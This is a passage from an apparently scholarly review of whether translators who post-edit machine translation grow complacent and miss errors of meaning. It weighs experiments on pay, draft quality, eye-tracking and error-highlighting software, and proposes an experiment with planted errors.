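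Whether post-editors check too little also depends on how much harm an error could do. Carmen Canfora and Angelika Ottmann, who study risk in translation, have classified the possible harms. Moorkens and colleagues describe this classification as ranging from miscommunication to injury or death.

Neural machine translation creates several risks. An error in a safety-critical text can hurt the people who rely on it. It may then be unclear whether the translator, the agency or the client is liable. A translator who pastes a confidential document into a free online system may also expose its contents. Complacency directly affects the first risk and can lead to a dispute over the second, but checking the output more carefully does not protect confidentiality.

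Errors in legal translation can stay hidden for a long time. Griebel (2024), in *Risiken der außerinstitutionellen (maschinellen) Rechtsübersetzung* ("Risks of non-institutional legal (machine) translation"), lists liability, confidentiality and the life cycle of legal documents among the features that set this field apart. A wrong clause in a contract may do no harm until the parties disagree years later. The translator will probably never hear about it, so her experience will suggest that the machine got the clause right.

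Christensen and colleagues observe that society tolerates no fatal errors from driverless cars but has grown used to imperfect translations. People probably do accept errors in most translations, but not in a leaflet that tells patients which drugs they can take together. To illustrate the difference, suppose a system loses the meaning of one sentence in 500 in both hotel reviews and drug leaflets, and a half-minute check catches 80% of these errors.

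If an error in a review wastes five minutes of a reader's time, each check saves on average

0.002 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.008 minutes,

or about half a second. If an error in a leaflet causes a week of illness, about 10,000 minutes, each check saves

0.002 × 0.8 × 10,000 = 16 minutes.

Checking the review wastes nearly all of the half-minute, while the benefit of checking the leaflet is more than 30 times the value of the time it takes. The machine is equally reliable on both texts, so the translator's experience of it is the same. If she has learned from hundreds of reviews that comparing sentences is rarely worthwhile, she may bring that habit to the leaflet, where it is no longer sensible. This answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because a level of checking that is rational for one text can be complacent for another.

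Canfora has also studied how companies choose between these levels of care. Nitzke, Canfora and colleagues (2024), in *Decisions in projects using machine translation and post-editing*, start from the fact that not every job is suitable for machine translation. The options range from no post-editing to full post-editing followed by revision. After interviewing 19 people involved in such decisions, they simplified an earlier decision tree, which now covers factors including the reliability of the machine's output, the purpose of the text and the quality it needs. These overlap with the secondary criteria of the 2000 model, which are reliability and the consequences of an error. The first step in the 2000 procedure is to consider how each option would affect the person doing the checking.

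The 2000 procedure would rule out automatic approval of the leaflet's warnings. It would favour a draft that the translator has to adopt deliberately and a reviser then compares with the English again. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas also thought automation was unwise, for the time being, where a mistranslation could have legal consequences or cause injury or death.

A less drastic option is to let the translator choose the level of automation. Moorkens and colleagues cite research from other fields in which people who had this choice had better situation awareness and felt more in control. As of 2024, they had found no evidence that translators could switch freely between ways of using machine translation. A translator who could turn off the machine drafts for the warnings would have to read the English, because she would have nothing else to translate from.

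## The case that post-editing differs from monitoring a machine

In the 1993 experiments, people whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly all of the automation's failures. A skeptic could cite this result to argue that translators differ from pilots, because post-editing looks like a single task that keeps a person busy. If translators still miss errors, the cause may be low pay and short deadlines rather than complacency.

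### A text that stands still

A wrong translation stays on the screen until someone changes it, unlike a malfunction in the gauge experiments. The translator can read it twice, look up a term, or come back to it after seeing the rest of the document. She decides when to confirm each segment, so she sets the pace.

A post-editor does part of the translation herself. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitored a machine better after a spell of manual work, and a post-editor who rewrites every third sentence gets such spells throughout the day. She also has the original next to each draft to check it against.

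These differences make checking easier, but they don't guarantee that anyone checks. The students in Skitka's study also had the correct readings on their screens, and they still followed most of the wrong instructions. A translator can go back to a text that doesn't change, but she has no reason to when the sentence is fluent.

The point about manual work depends on what she does when she edits. In the 1996 experiment, people took back the task the machine had been doing, but a translator who improves the Spanish without reading the English is not translating. Rewriting also protects her least where the draft seems to need no rewriting, as with *Tome este medicamento con aspirina*, and she has less to rewrite as the machine's Spanish gets better.

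### Distrust and unnecessary changes

A person who distrusts a machine should, if anything, check its output too much, and may "correct" sentences that were already fine. This over-editing looks like the opposite of complacency. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) cites surveys in which professional translators viewed machine translation negatively. Its experiment shows what such translators do when they believe that a machine wrote all the text in front of them.

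Ten in-house translators at a multinational insurance company each received 150 consecutive segments of a German document, with translations into English, French or Italian. Professional translators had written half, and a system trained partly on the company's own texts had produced the rest. The researchers told the participants that all the translations were machine translations. The participants had 90 minutes to correct spelling and grammar, but not style, and to flag wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors.

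| Language | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13% | 25% |
| French | 28% | 38% |
| Italian | 27% | 20% |

The translators edited significantly more machine segments than human ones in English and French. In Italian they edited more of the human segments, but the difference was not significant. One translator complained that the machine had "overcorrected" a sentence that a person had written.

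This doesn't show that the translators edited too much. Human translations contain errors too, and mixing the two sources created new ones. For example, the human and machine translations used different French terms for *Einzelfirma* (sole proprietorship), so a translator had good reason to make the terms match. The experiment also had no comparison group who knew which segments a human had translated, so it can't show that distrust caused any of the edits.

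The figures could also mean that the translators checked too little. Although they believed a machine had written every segment, they left about three quarters of the segments untouched. They had an average of 36 seconds per segment, including the time to flag errors, and three of the ten did not finish. Fischer and Läubli did not count the errors the translators left in, so the untouched segments could reflect good drafts, hurried checking or both.

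The machine system in that experiment predates the wide use of large language models. Newer work suggests that human editors are fairly restrained. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), human post-editors changed 52.2% of segments, while language models editing human drafts changed 87 to 99%. The people tended to revise drafts that followed the source too literally, whereas the models left those alone and rewrote the freer ones.

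The best recent evidence of over-editing comes from *skLEP* (2025), a set of language tests partly translated into Slovak by machine. Annotators looked at 30 items that a native speaker had chosen to post-edit and 30 that the speaker had left alone. They thought that 16 of the 30 edited items had needed no correction. Among the 30 unedited items, they found one fault, a missing capital letter. This editor apparently changed too much and missed almost nothing, but 60 items are a small sample, and building a dataset differs from translating for a client.

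Even heavy editing may leave the machine's version largely in place. *Beyond Human-Only* (2024) compared English–German translations that people and machines had produced and edited in different combinations. Versions that started from the same draft remained very similar after post-editing. This shows that an editor can make many changes without translating the text afresh, but it doesn't prove that editors missed errors, since much of a good draft should be kept.

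The argument from over-editing fails mainly because it counts edits instead of detected errors. Suppose that two of 100 drafts get the source's meaning wrong. A translator who changes 40 drafts to suit her taste but overlooks both errors has an edit rate of 40% and a detection rate of zero. Another who changes only the two wrong drafts has an edit rate of 2% and a detection rate of 100%. The translator of the drug leaflet could change *con aspirina* to *junto con aspirina* ("together with aspirin") without adding the missing "not".

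Translators may also distrust the wrong sentences. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), readers judged whether literary excerpts came from a person or a machine. They were right in 34 of 60 cases, which is no better than chance. When they compared two versions of the same passage, they thought the version they preferred was the human one in 28 of 30 cases. These readers did not have a translator's duties, but if translators judge similarly, they will suspect clumsy sentences and trust fluent ones.

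### Does trust make translators less accurate?

Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien (2024), in *Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity*, found that translators who trusted the machine more produced more accurate work, the reverse of what we would expect if missed errors came from excessive trust. They hired 11 English–Spanish translators at €20 an hour to post-edit legal contracts in 13 sessions of 45 minutes. They warned the translators that any mistranslation could have critical legal consequences, but told them it didn't matter if they didn't finish a text.

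The translators first rated their attitudes on seven-point scales, and an expert reviewer then scored each segment from 1 to 4 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how well a translation preserves the meaning. Adequacy correlated at 0.58 with trust in post-editing and at −0.58 with the belief that machine translation threatens the profession. The more trusting translators also tended to work faster, with a correlation of 0.37.

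But the question about trust was whether post-editing could help the translator deliver a professional job. A translator who expects errors in the drafts can still answer yes if she is confident of correcting them. Good translators may also feel less threatened by machines, in which case skill would explain both the attitude and the accuracy.

One result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that positive attitudes go with better work. Translators who liked post-editing worked faster (a correlation of 0.43) but scored lower for adequacy (−0.31). We would expect this if enthusiasts checked less, but with only 11 people, neither this correlation nor the one for trust is strong evidence. The published p-values also seem to have been calculated as if the 143 texts were independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

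Since then, many translators have taken up generative AI by choice. Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, surveyed 268 translators who use it. Those who rated their AI skills higher, including their ability to find and correct its errors, tended to use it more often (a correlation of 0.39) and for more complex work. Mao and Zheng measured the effects on professional identity and did not test whether these translators could find the errors.

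Surveys of the whole profession may also exaggerate how much post-editors distrust machines, because the most distrustful translators can refuse to use them. *Psychological consequences of the digital transformation of the translation industry* (Christensen, Bundgaard and Flanagan, 2024) reports that 46% of the Danish certified translators surveyed in October 2023 never used the machine translation built into their translation tools, and only 6% had ever used generative AI for translation. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this is disuse, which is little evidence of how carefully the other translators check machine output.

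### Lower rates and tighter deadlines

The argument from working conditions is that post-editors do miss errors, but because of the way the industry treats them. In *Translation in the neoliberal era*, published in 2020, before the present language models, Moorkens described freelancers who struggled with demands for speed, technology they had not chosen and constant pressure on prices. He added that freelance work had given other translators more control over their lives. In *Digitalisation, neo-Taylorism and translation in the 2020s*, Baumgarten and Bourgadel are more critical. They see online platforms reviving Taylorism, the management of work as small, closely measured tasks, at the expense of largely underpaid professionals.

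Translators' accounts support part of this. Mao and Zheng interviewed 41 translators in spring 2025, nearly all Chinese, and 51.2% reported lower rates, tighter deadlines and less work. They thought these effects were worse than those of earlier machine translation. Clients often gave freelancers AI drafts to post-edit at reduced rates. One client asked a translator to disclose any use of AI and then paid less for the job.

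In the Danish survey, 36% of translators agreed that technology forced them to work much faster or more often, while 23% disagreed. Although 42% feared for their jobs, only 12% felt that technological development made them insecure about their own performance. The survey had 82 respondents, not all of whom answered these questions, and Christensen and colleagues found the sample too small to test statistically what explained the stress.

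A lower rate can reduce checking because it leaves the translator less time for each sentence. Suppose she needs to earn €30 an hour. At six cents a word, she has to finish 500 words, or 25 sentences of 20 words, and has 144 seconds for each sentence. At three cents, she has to finish 50 sentences and has 72 seconds for each. A half-minute comparison with the source now takes about 40% of her time instead of 20%. The machine's draft saves her some typing, so she may still manage, but if it saves less than the 72 seconds per sentence she has lost, the comparison is easy to cut.

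None of these researchers counted missed errors, so the link between pay and accuracy is an inference, though a plausible one. It is also compatible with complacency as an explanation. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, a high workload can trigger complacency, and a translator with ten other things to verify in 72 seconds has a high workload. Low pay could therefore be a cause of complacency, in which case her employer is at least as much to blame as she is.

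The two explanations do differ in whether the translator knows she has skipped the comparison. One translator may skip it deliberately because the fee doesn't cover the work. Another may believe she has checked the sentence when she has only read the Spanish. Both leave the same error in the leaflet. Better pay and more time should help the first translator, but the second may still not look at the English.

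### Who is responsible for the text

Automation can also make it unclear whose job it is to catch an error. In *From responsibilities to responsibility*, Herbert, do Carmo and colleagues (2023) surveyed 38 project managers and translators working for a company that was automating job allocation. All 38 said that their responsibilities were clear. But when the 11 project managers listed their three main duties, only five named assigning projects, the most common answer. One translator said that "you can always collectively blame the algorithm" if something went wrong.

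The system also affected workload. One manager praised it because translators sometimes accepted jobs they did not seem to have time for. But 12 of the 18 in-house translators welcomed being able to manage their own workload or choose their projects. Herbert and colleagues also cite research in which translators felt less responsible for a text when a platform had split it among several people.

The company's system assigned translations but did not produce them, so the survey can't show that unclear responsibility leads to mistranslations. But a post-editor who assumes that the agency, the software or a later reviser is responsible for the text might check less, like Skitka's students who felt that the aid had taken over. That would again make working conditions a source of complacency.

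Jiménez Crespo (2024) surveyed 41 translators in the United States in May 2024 for *Exploring professional translators' attitudes towards control and autonomy*, and most felt they had some control. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their control over their tools at 76 on average and their ability to choose when to use them at 81. They rated the control they expected to have once AI became part of their work much lower, at 47. They expected to lose control mainly to technology companies, agencies and clients, not to the machines.

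This makes it harder to blame missed errors in 2024 on a general loss of control. But a small group of volunteers, mostly freelancers, may not represent the people who work for the most demanding platforms. People can also feel in control and still check too little, as drivers can on a familiar road.

In *Human-Centered AI and the Future of Translation Technologies*, Jiménez-Crespo (2025) analysed written answers from 50 translators. Many connected their wish for control with their responsibility for the final text. They wanted to be able to switch off AI suggestions for a project or a single passage, and they objected to segments that they could not edit. Several had more freedom with direct clients than with agencies, which more often insisted on particular tools.

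One respondent wanted a sentence to count as translated only after the user had ticked a box to show human approval. That would settle who is responsible, but a translator can tick a box as quickly as she can confirm a segment.

### What better conditions would change

Suppose an agency doubled its fee for the drug leaflet and dropped the deadline, while the quality of the machine's drafts stayed the same. If the nature of the task already protects post-editors from complacency, little would change, because they were missing few errors of meaning before. If poor working conditions are to blame for missed errors, the number should fall sharply, to about what the same translators would miss when revising a colleague's work with similar errors.

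If complacency is a cause, checking should also improve when translators have more time, because they can give more attention to comparing the translation with the source. An improvement alone would therefore not show that working conditions were the whole explanation. The two explanations should lead to different results if machine errors then became rarer while pay and time stayed generous.

| Explanation | More pay and time, same drafts | Errors then become rarer |
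|---|---|---|
| The task protects the translator | Little change | She catches about the same share |
| Poor conditions cause the misses | Far fewer missed errors | She catches about the same share |
| Complacency causes the misses | Fewer missed errors, but some remain | She catches a smaller share, especially after many good drafts in a row |

Both explanations could be true. Pay might explain most of the errors that translators miss in cheap, hurried jobs, and complacency most of those they miss in well-paid ones. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to plant errors of meaning in the drafts and vary both the time available and how often the errors occur. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien paid participants by the hour and did not require them to finish, but they had no hurried group for comparison and planted no errors.

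## Do post-editors miss more errors when machine output improves?

If complacency makes post-editors miss errors, they should catch a smaller share of the machine's errors as those errors become rarer. In two experiments, students did catch a smaller share in better drafts. The experiments with professionals mostly measured the quality of the finished text, which can improve even if the translator catches a smaller share of the errors, because a better draft has fewer errors to begin with.

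### A smaller share of fewer errors

The number of machine errors that reach the reader is

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose a translator post-edits 1,000 segments, 100 of which contain an error. She catches 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. Then her agency switches to a better system, and she catches only 40% of the errors.

| Errors in the draft | Detection rate | Errors left |
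|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 40 | 40% | 24 |
| 20 | 40% | 12 |

The post-editor's detection rate halves with either of the better drafts, but the finished text gets worse with the 40-error draft and better with the 20-error draft. She would have to catch half of the 40 errors to leave as few as before. With the 20-error draft, she would leave no more than before even if she didn't check it at all. The detection rate measures how well she checks, but a patient reading the leaflet is affected by how many errors are left and how serious they are.

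### Students and more fluent drafts

*BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) compared how students edited two French translations of a British newspaper editorial about the future of the European Union. GPT-5, a large language model, produced both. The first prompt asked only for a translation. The second also asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and for natural French that did not copy English phrasing.

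Twelve master's students in translation, all native French speakers, each received one of the two drafts at random. They had 110 minutes to fully post-edit the 594-word editorial and did not know how the researchers had produced the draft. Two experienced translators had already agreed on the errors in each draft, 31 in the plain one and 24 in the idiomatic one.

Students with the idiomatic draft made about 21 changes each, compared with 36 for those with the plain draft. They also left 71% of the machine's errors untouched, compared with 49%. For example, the editorial mentioned a war that had "horrified European populations". In the idiomatic draft, the war had deeply shocked *les opinions publiques* (public opinion), which is good French but omits "European". Three of the six students did not restore it.

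An earlier experiment comparing neural with statistical translation had a similar result. In 2014 Masaru Yamada had 43 Japanese students post-edit a statistical system's translation of an English text about Steve Jobs. For *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019), he had 28 new students post-edit a neural translation of the same text. He counted only major errors, and he counted an error as remaining if a student missed it or failed to correct it properly.

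The table gives averages per student. The last column uses Yamada's way of counting for both experiments.

| Draft | Machine errors | Left untouched | Left untouched or not properly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, plain | 31 | 15.3 (49%) | 21.5 (69%) |
| GPT-5, idiomatic | 24 | 17.0 (71%) | 20.3 (84%) |
| Statistical, 2014 | 31 major | not reported | 6.9 (22%) |
| Neural, 2017 | 10 major | not reported | 3.2 (32%) |

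In both experiments, post-editors left a larger share of the errors in the better draft. In Yamada's, the number of errors left still fell by more than half, as in the third row of the arithmetic. In the French experiment, whether the number fell depends on which errors are counted. Students left more errors untouched in the idiomatic draft, although it had fewer at the start. If failed corrections are counted too, slightly fewer machine errors remained. Including the errors that students introduced, the average number of errors in a finished text fell from 27.3 to 22.3, because students who changed less also introduced fewer errors.

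These totals give a lost word and a slightly awkward phrase equal weight. Scourneau and De Faria Pires report that their annotators sometimes judged the errors in the idiomatic draft to be more serious, so a text with fewer errors was not necessarily safer.

Neither experiment is large enough to answer the question. One student with the plain draft left about three quarters of its errors untouched, more than most of the students with the idiomatic draft, and with six people per group, one careless student can affect the result. Yamada's two groups studied three years apart, and in his conclusion he describes the difference in their correction rates as not significant. His students also rated post-editing the neural draft at 79% of the effort of ordinary translation and the statistical draft at 75%, which does not suggest that the better draft made them relax.

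A third experiment shows which errors students leave, though it has no second draft for comparison. In *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, Mihalache and Varela Salinas asked 20 Spanish undergraduates to translate a 127-word German news report on inflation with ChatGPT-4.5 and then post-edit the result. They recorded 132 instances in which a student corrected an error, left one uncorrected, or changed something that was already right.

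| What the student did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Corrected a machine error | 37 |
| Left a machine error | 23 |
| Replaced a machine error with another error | 7 |
| Replaced correct wording with an error | 28 |
| Replaced correct wording with other correct wording | 37 |

The students corrected 55% of the 67 machine errors but introduced 28 new ones, so the total fell only from 67 to 58. They corrected seven typographical errors, which are visible in the Spanish alone, but only three of the 12 tense errors. The right Spanish past tense depended on the period the German report described, so a wrong one could still look like good Spanish.

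All 132 instances come from 12 of the 20 students. The other eight have none, not even a corrected machine error. Mihalache and Varela Salinas treat those eight students' texts as free of errors, which would be surprising, since all the students used the same prompt and received only slightly different drafts. It is safest to apply the figures only to the 12. The students' German was also closer to intermediate than professional level, so they may have compared a sentence with the source and still missed the error.

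### Why errors of meaning are hard to see

A reader can spot a wrong verb ending or a clumsy phrase from the translation alone, but has to compare it with the source to find a missing "not". Lay users lose more trust over awkward wording than over errors of meaning, according to research cited by Carpuat and colleagues. If smooth wording also makes professionals more confident, they will compare fewer smooth sentences with the source, even though comparing them is the only way to find errors like a missing "not".

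A simpler explanation for a falling detection rate is that the remaining errors can be harder to catch, even if people check exactly as before. Suppose that 80 of the 100 errors in the old draft are visible in the translation and 20 are hidden. The translator catches 90% of the visible errors, which is 72, and 40% of the hidden ones, which is eight, so her overall detection rate is 80%. A new system then removes all the visible errors and none of the hidden ones. Checking as before, she again catches eight of the 20 hidden errors, but her overall detection rate is now 40%.

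This reproduces the third row of the first table without assuming any complacency. The second row is harder to explain without it. If 20 of that draft's 40 errors were visible and 20 were hidden, the same translator would catch 26 and leave 14. She would leave 24 only if she checked less than before or the new system made more hidden errors than the old one.

Yamada's data fit the idea that the difficult errors remain. The two sentences that his students most often got wrong in the neural draft had also caused the most trouble in the statistical draft. The neural system resolved two other sentences that had been difficult in 2014.

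In one of the persistent sentences, Gil Amelio, who then ran Apple, "turned to" the company NeXT. The machine's Japanese translation meant that he had moved there, as if he had changed jobs. This sentence accounted for 38% of all the errors that students left, and they edited it less than the average sentence, so most of them probably didn't notice the error. In the other, Jobs "was credited" as an executive producer of *Toy Story*, and the machine wrote that he had become a member. Students edited this sentence more than average, but some replaced the error with another, such as saying that he had invested money.

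A count of errors in the finished text includes three kinds that Yamada distinguished, and only one of them, carelessness, might reflect complacency. A careless translator knows what the source means but does not attend to it. In the other two cases, the translator sees a problem but cannot solve it, or compares the sentences but has learned the wrong meaning of a phrase such as "turn to".

### Experts and professionals

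Experienced people should recognise errors better, so their results are a better guide to whether they check. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, analysed 24 scientific abstracts on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Three neural systems had translated the abstracts from English into French. Sixteen researchers in the field and four people with a background in translation or linguistics took part, without knowing which system had produced a draft. The four could include students and professors, so their results do not represent working translators.

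The researchers left 68 of 353 machine errors (19%) unchanged, while the translation group left 131 of 358 (37%). But Minder and colleagues had encouraged the researchers to edit abstracts of their own publications. Someone who wrote the English knows what the French should mean and has less need to look at the source. The difference therefore shows how useful it is to know the content, and does not establish that the translation group checked less.

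Human annotators scored the drafts from DeepL highest, followed by those from Systran and then eTranslation, the European Commission's system. After editing, however, the texts that had started as Systran drafts scored highest, averaging 89.7 out of 100, against 84.5 for those from DeepL.

The kinds of errors may explain this. Going by the published averages, DeepL made about 10 errors per abstract and Systran about 14. About a quarter of DeepL's errors affected the content, or roughly 2.4 per abstract, compared with a tenth of Systran's, or roughly 1.4. Systran's drafts contained more errors overall but fewer content errors, which are hard to see. The best draft for a post-editor may be the one with the fewest hidden errors, even if it needs more work. But the three systems shared only 24 abstracts, so the order of the finished texts could easily be due to chance. The translation group also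 produced its weakest texts from eTranslation, the poorest system, so for them a much worse draft did mean a worse result.

*Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues, 2021) is the largest comparison with professionals. Fifteen professional post-editors worked on 99 segments of news, legal, business and technical text, translated from English into Czech. The drafts came from 13 neural systems of varying quality. Other documents came with a human translation or with no draft, to be translated from scratch. Each person received a mixture. Seventeen other professionals then reviewed the results and rated each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical).

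Zouhar and colleagues found no significant relationship between the quality of a system and the severity of the errors left after editing. They measured quality by BLEU, an automatic score of how closely a machine's wording matches a human translation. Better machines did not lead to worse texts, but the post-editors may still have caught a smaller share of the errors, if the better drafts contained fewer errors and the finished texts were equally good. The post-editors may instead have checked carefully throughout, if most of what the reviewers marked had little to do with the machine. The researchers did not count the errors in every draft, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

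Their experiment includes a rare comparison with translation done without machine output. On average, reviewers found errors with a total severity of 0.61 per segment in texts translated from scratch. For one of the strongest systems, the figure was 0.83 before post-editing and 0.28 afterwards. Its post-editors may have missed some errors, but they produced a better text than the people who had no draft. They also spent longer, about eight seconds per word compared with six, so extra care may explain part of the difference. The reviewers could record only the errors they noticed, so these figures leave out any fluent errors that both the post-editor and the reviewer missed.

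In an older experiment, *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity*, Sanchez-Torron and Koehn (2016) varied quality more systematically. They built nine statistical systems by repeatedly halving the amount of training text. Nine professional translators post-edited the systems' Spanish translations of English news. Each translator worked with all nine systems but never saw the same sentence twice, so differences between translators could not easily be mistaken for differences between systems.

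The worst system led to the worst finished text. After editing, nearly a quarter of its sentences fell below the quality threshold and 4.8 serious errors remained per thousand words, compared with 11% and 1.7 for the best system. There was no steady trend between these two, and the sixth-best system led to the best finished text. Almost all the remaining serious errors were errors of meaning, mostly mistranslations. So even when clumsy statistical output gave professionals plenty to correct, the errors they missed were mainly ones that require comparison with the source to detect.

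Taken together, the experiments with professionals give no sign that better drafts make the finished text worse. They provide much less evidence about the detection rate, and their drafts came from systems that predate current language models. Those systems probably made serious errors more often, which matters because complacency should grow as errors become rarer.

### Do post-editors read the source?

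Complacency, as Parasuraman and Manzey model it, would first appear in where people look. For her dissertation, *A translation robot for each translator?*, Daems (2016) recorded the eye movements of students and professionals as they translated and post-edited general texts from English into Dutch. When post-editing, they paid more attention to the translation than to the source.

Post-editors have to correct the translation, and a short look at the source may be enough to confirm a simple sentence, so a focus on the translation does not by itself amount to neglect. Daems also found that students looked at the translation more often when they post-edited, while professionals' eye movements remained much the same in both kinds of work. The case for a change in attention like the one Metzger and Parasuraman linked to missed conflicts among air traffic controllers would be stronger if the professionals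 had shown it too.

In Daems's experiment, post-edited texts were somewhat more accurate in meaning than those translated from scratch, and professionals made fewer errors of meaning than students. Her work predates the spread of neural translation systems, whose fluent output gives translators fewer reasons to check the source text.

The evidence of neglect is more direct for students. Scourneau and De Faria Pires cite a 2022 study by Volkart and colleagues, in which students left about half of a neural system's errors uncorrected. Unless they had to consult the source first, the students almost ignored it and edited the translation as if it were an ordinary text in their own language. Full post-editing requires a comparison with the source, so they did not meet a clear standard. Of all the student research, this finding most closely matches the working definition of complacency, but it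 does not show that a good draft caused the neglect, because the students might have treated a bad one the same way.

Looking at a text for longer does not necessarily help post-editors. In *Investigating post-editing*, Stasimioti and Sosoni (2021) tracked the eye movements of ten experienced and ten novice translators as they edited two short educational texts that Google's neural system had translated from English into Greek. The researchers then checked whether each word had needed a change.

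| Average per text | Experienced | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 7.2 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Time spent looking at either text | 5.8 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| Necessary edits made correctly | 26 | 17 |
| Necessary edits not made | 11 | 17 |
| Unnecessary changes of wording | 8 | 4 |

The novices looked at the texts for longer than the experienced translators but missed more errors. This is most likely because they found the texts harder, though some may also have looked at a wrong word without noticing the error. The published totals combine time spent on the source and on the translation, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the experienced translators compared the two more often.

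The experienced group was also more critical of machine translation before the experiment. It caught more errors but also made more unnecessary changes, even though everyone had instructions to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible. Scepticism may have helped these translators find errors, or their skill may explain both their opinion of the machine and their results. They still left more than a quarter of the necessary edits undone. They worked without time pressure, but had no dictionaries or internet access. A single annotator decided which edits were necessary.

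### An experiment that could settle it

Under the working definition, complacency means checking less than some standard and performing worse as a result. Most of these experiments measured only the errors in the finished text. The eye-tracking experiments recorded attention but did not vary the quality of the drafts, and the experiments that compared better and worse drafts did not record how often people consulted the source. Comparing post-editing with translation from scratch does not test for complacency either, because translators, like the students with an aid in Skitka's simulated flight, can do better overall with a machine and still miss too many of its errors.

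Two earlier experiments supply parts of a better design. In *The impact of translation competence on error recognition of neural MT*, Schaeffer describes how he and his colleagues had students and professionals revise complete texts containing known errors by human translators. Stasimioti and Sosoni report that the students corrected significantly fewer of these errors than the professionals and took longer over each correction. In *Translation Quality and Error Recognition in Professional Neural Machine Translation Post-Editing*, Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra first identified the kinds of errors the European Commission's neural system made, then showed professional translators single sentences with such errors and tracked their eye movements.

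Researchers who plant errors in a text know how many of them there are to find. But a test that uses a single sentence cannot reproduce the effect of reading two hundred good drafts in a row, and one that uses a text full of human errors does not show how people treat a machine that is nearly always right.

A decisive experiment would therefore need a long text. Suppose professional translators post-edit 1,000 segments of medical instructions, and 20 segments contain a planted error of meaning, such as a lost "not" or a wrong dose. In half of the versions, the other segments contain 80 errors that are easy to see in the translation, and in the rest they contain none. Each version then has either 100 errors or 20, as in the arithmetic above, but the 20 planted errors are always the same. If translators catch fewer of those 20 when the other 80 are absent, the reason cannot be that the errors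 are harder to catch.

Each sentence with a planted error would also have a plain and an idiomatic version, both containing the same error. Every translator would see ten of each. This would separate the effect of fluent wording from the effect of rare errors. Scourneau and De Faria Pires could not separate them because their plain and idiomatic drafts differed in both fluency and error frequency.

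The experiment would also need a standard for checking. The instructions could require translators to compare every segment with the source, and an eye tracker would record each segment that someone confirmed without looking at it. A separate group of equally qualified translators could search the same planted sentences only for errors of meaning. If this group found 18 of the 20 errors, the other two would be too hard for most professionals, and missing them should not be attributed to complacency. Another group could translate the 20 sentences from scratch to show how often people leave out a "not" when they work without a machine.

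Such a test would be expensive but feasible. At 40 seconds per segment, 1,000 segments take about 11 hours. The highlighting experiment *QE4PE* recruited 42 professionals, and with 21 translators on each version, there would be 420 chances per version to catch a planted error. However, translators differ greatly. In Yamada's experiment, individual students corrected between 40% and 90% of the neural system's major errors. It would be better for each translator to edit two different texts, one with the extra errors and one without. Half of the translators would need to start with the text containing extra errors, because someone who has just found many errors is likely to start the next text more alert.

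The experimenters would pay by the hour and set no deadline, so that low rates could not explain the result. They could then repeat the test under time pressure. The main outcomes would point to different explanations:

| Planted errors caught | Looks at the source | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same share in all conditions | No change | Earlier detection rates fell because the remaining errors were harder |
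| Fewer in idiomatic sentences, however many other errors there are | No change | Fluent wording hides the error |
| Fewer when other errors are rare | Fewer | Complacency, with attention moving away from the source |
| Fewer when other errors are rare | No change | Possibly complacency, with less thorough reading |

The last outcome would be the hardest to interpret, because an eye tracker cannot show how thoroughly someone reads.

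## Do error highlights and other aids help people check?

Software could help a translator check a draft by highlighting words that may be wrong. But this software, like the machine translation it checks, is reliable and still imperfect. If she starts to treat every unmarked sentence as correct, she is trusting the highlights too much, as she might otherwise have trusted the draft.

### How software marks doubtful words

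Quality estimation can score a whole segment or mark individual words. One way to mark words is to train a model on translations whose errors people have labelled. XCOMET, a widely used model of this kind, reads the source and the translation together, scores the segment, and labels stretches of the translation as minor, major or critical errors.

Another way to choose which words to highlight is to use the translation system's own uncertainty. The system assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. *QE4PE* tested a version that ran each sentence through the system ten times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and highlighted the words whose probability varied most from run to run. This method needs no human labels, but it does require access to the system's internals, which customers of a commercial service usually lack.

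Neither method accurately predicted which words professional translators chose to edit. On a scale from 0 to 1, uncertainty scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, and XCOMET scored 0.16 and 0.19. A single translator's edits scored only about 0.54 against the consensus of three, because translators disagree with one another.

A lost "not" is particularly hard to highlight because highlights mark words in the translation, and the error is a missing word. Every word in *Tome este medicamento con aspirina* correctly translates something in the English, so a program could at best mark a neighbouring word such as *Tome*. The system may also have been confident when it left out the "not", in which case highlights based on its uncertainty would miss the error.

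### Highlights for 24 post-editors

Of the 42 professionals in *QE4PE*, 24 did the main post-editing, 12 into Italian and 12 into Dutch. They worked on 325 segments from medical abstracts and social media posts. Each translator had one of four versions of the screen:

- no highlights
- highlights from XCOMET
- highlights from the translation system's uncertainty
- highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed when they edited the same drafts

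The last version shows roughly how well highlights could work if the software were as good as people. The researchers ranked the translators by speed, then spread fast and slow ones evenly across the versions, with three translators per version in each language.

No version made translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered more than the highlights. The translators later edited some texts without highlights, which gave a baseline for each person's speed. With highlights, two thirds of them were slower on the medical abstracts, taking up to twice as long, and two thirds were faster on the social media posts, working up to three times as fast. The researchers suggest that translators stop to look up a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix an awkward phrase in a post.

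Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch translators with highlights changed about a third less. The table also shows how many serious errors remained in a sample of 148 segments, averaged over three translators. The Italian drafts of these segments had 55 serious errors, and the Dutch drafts had 39.

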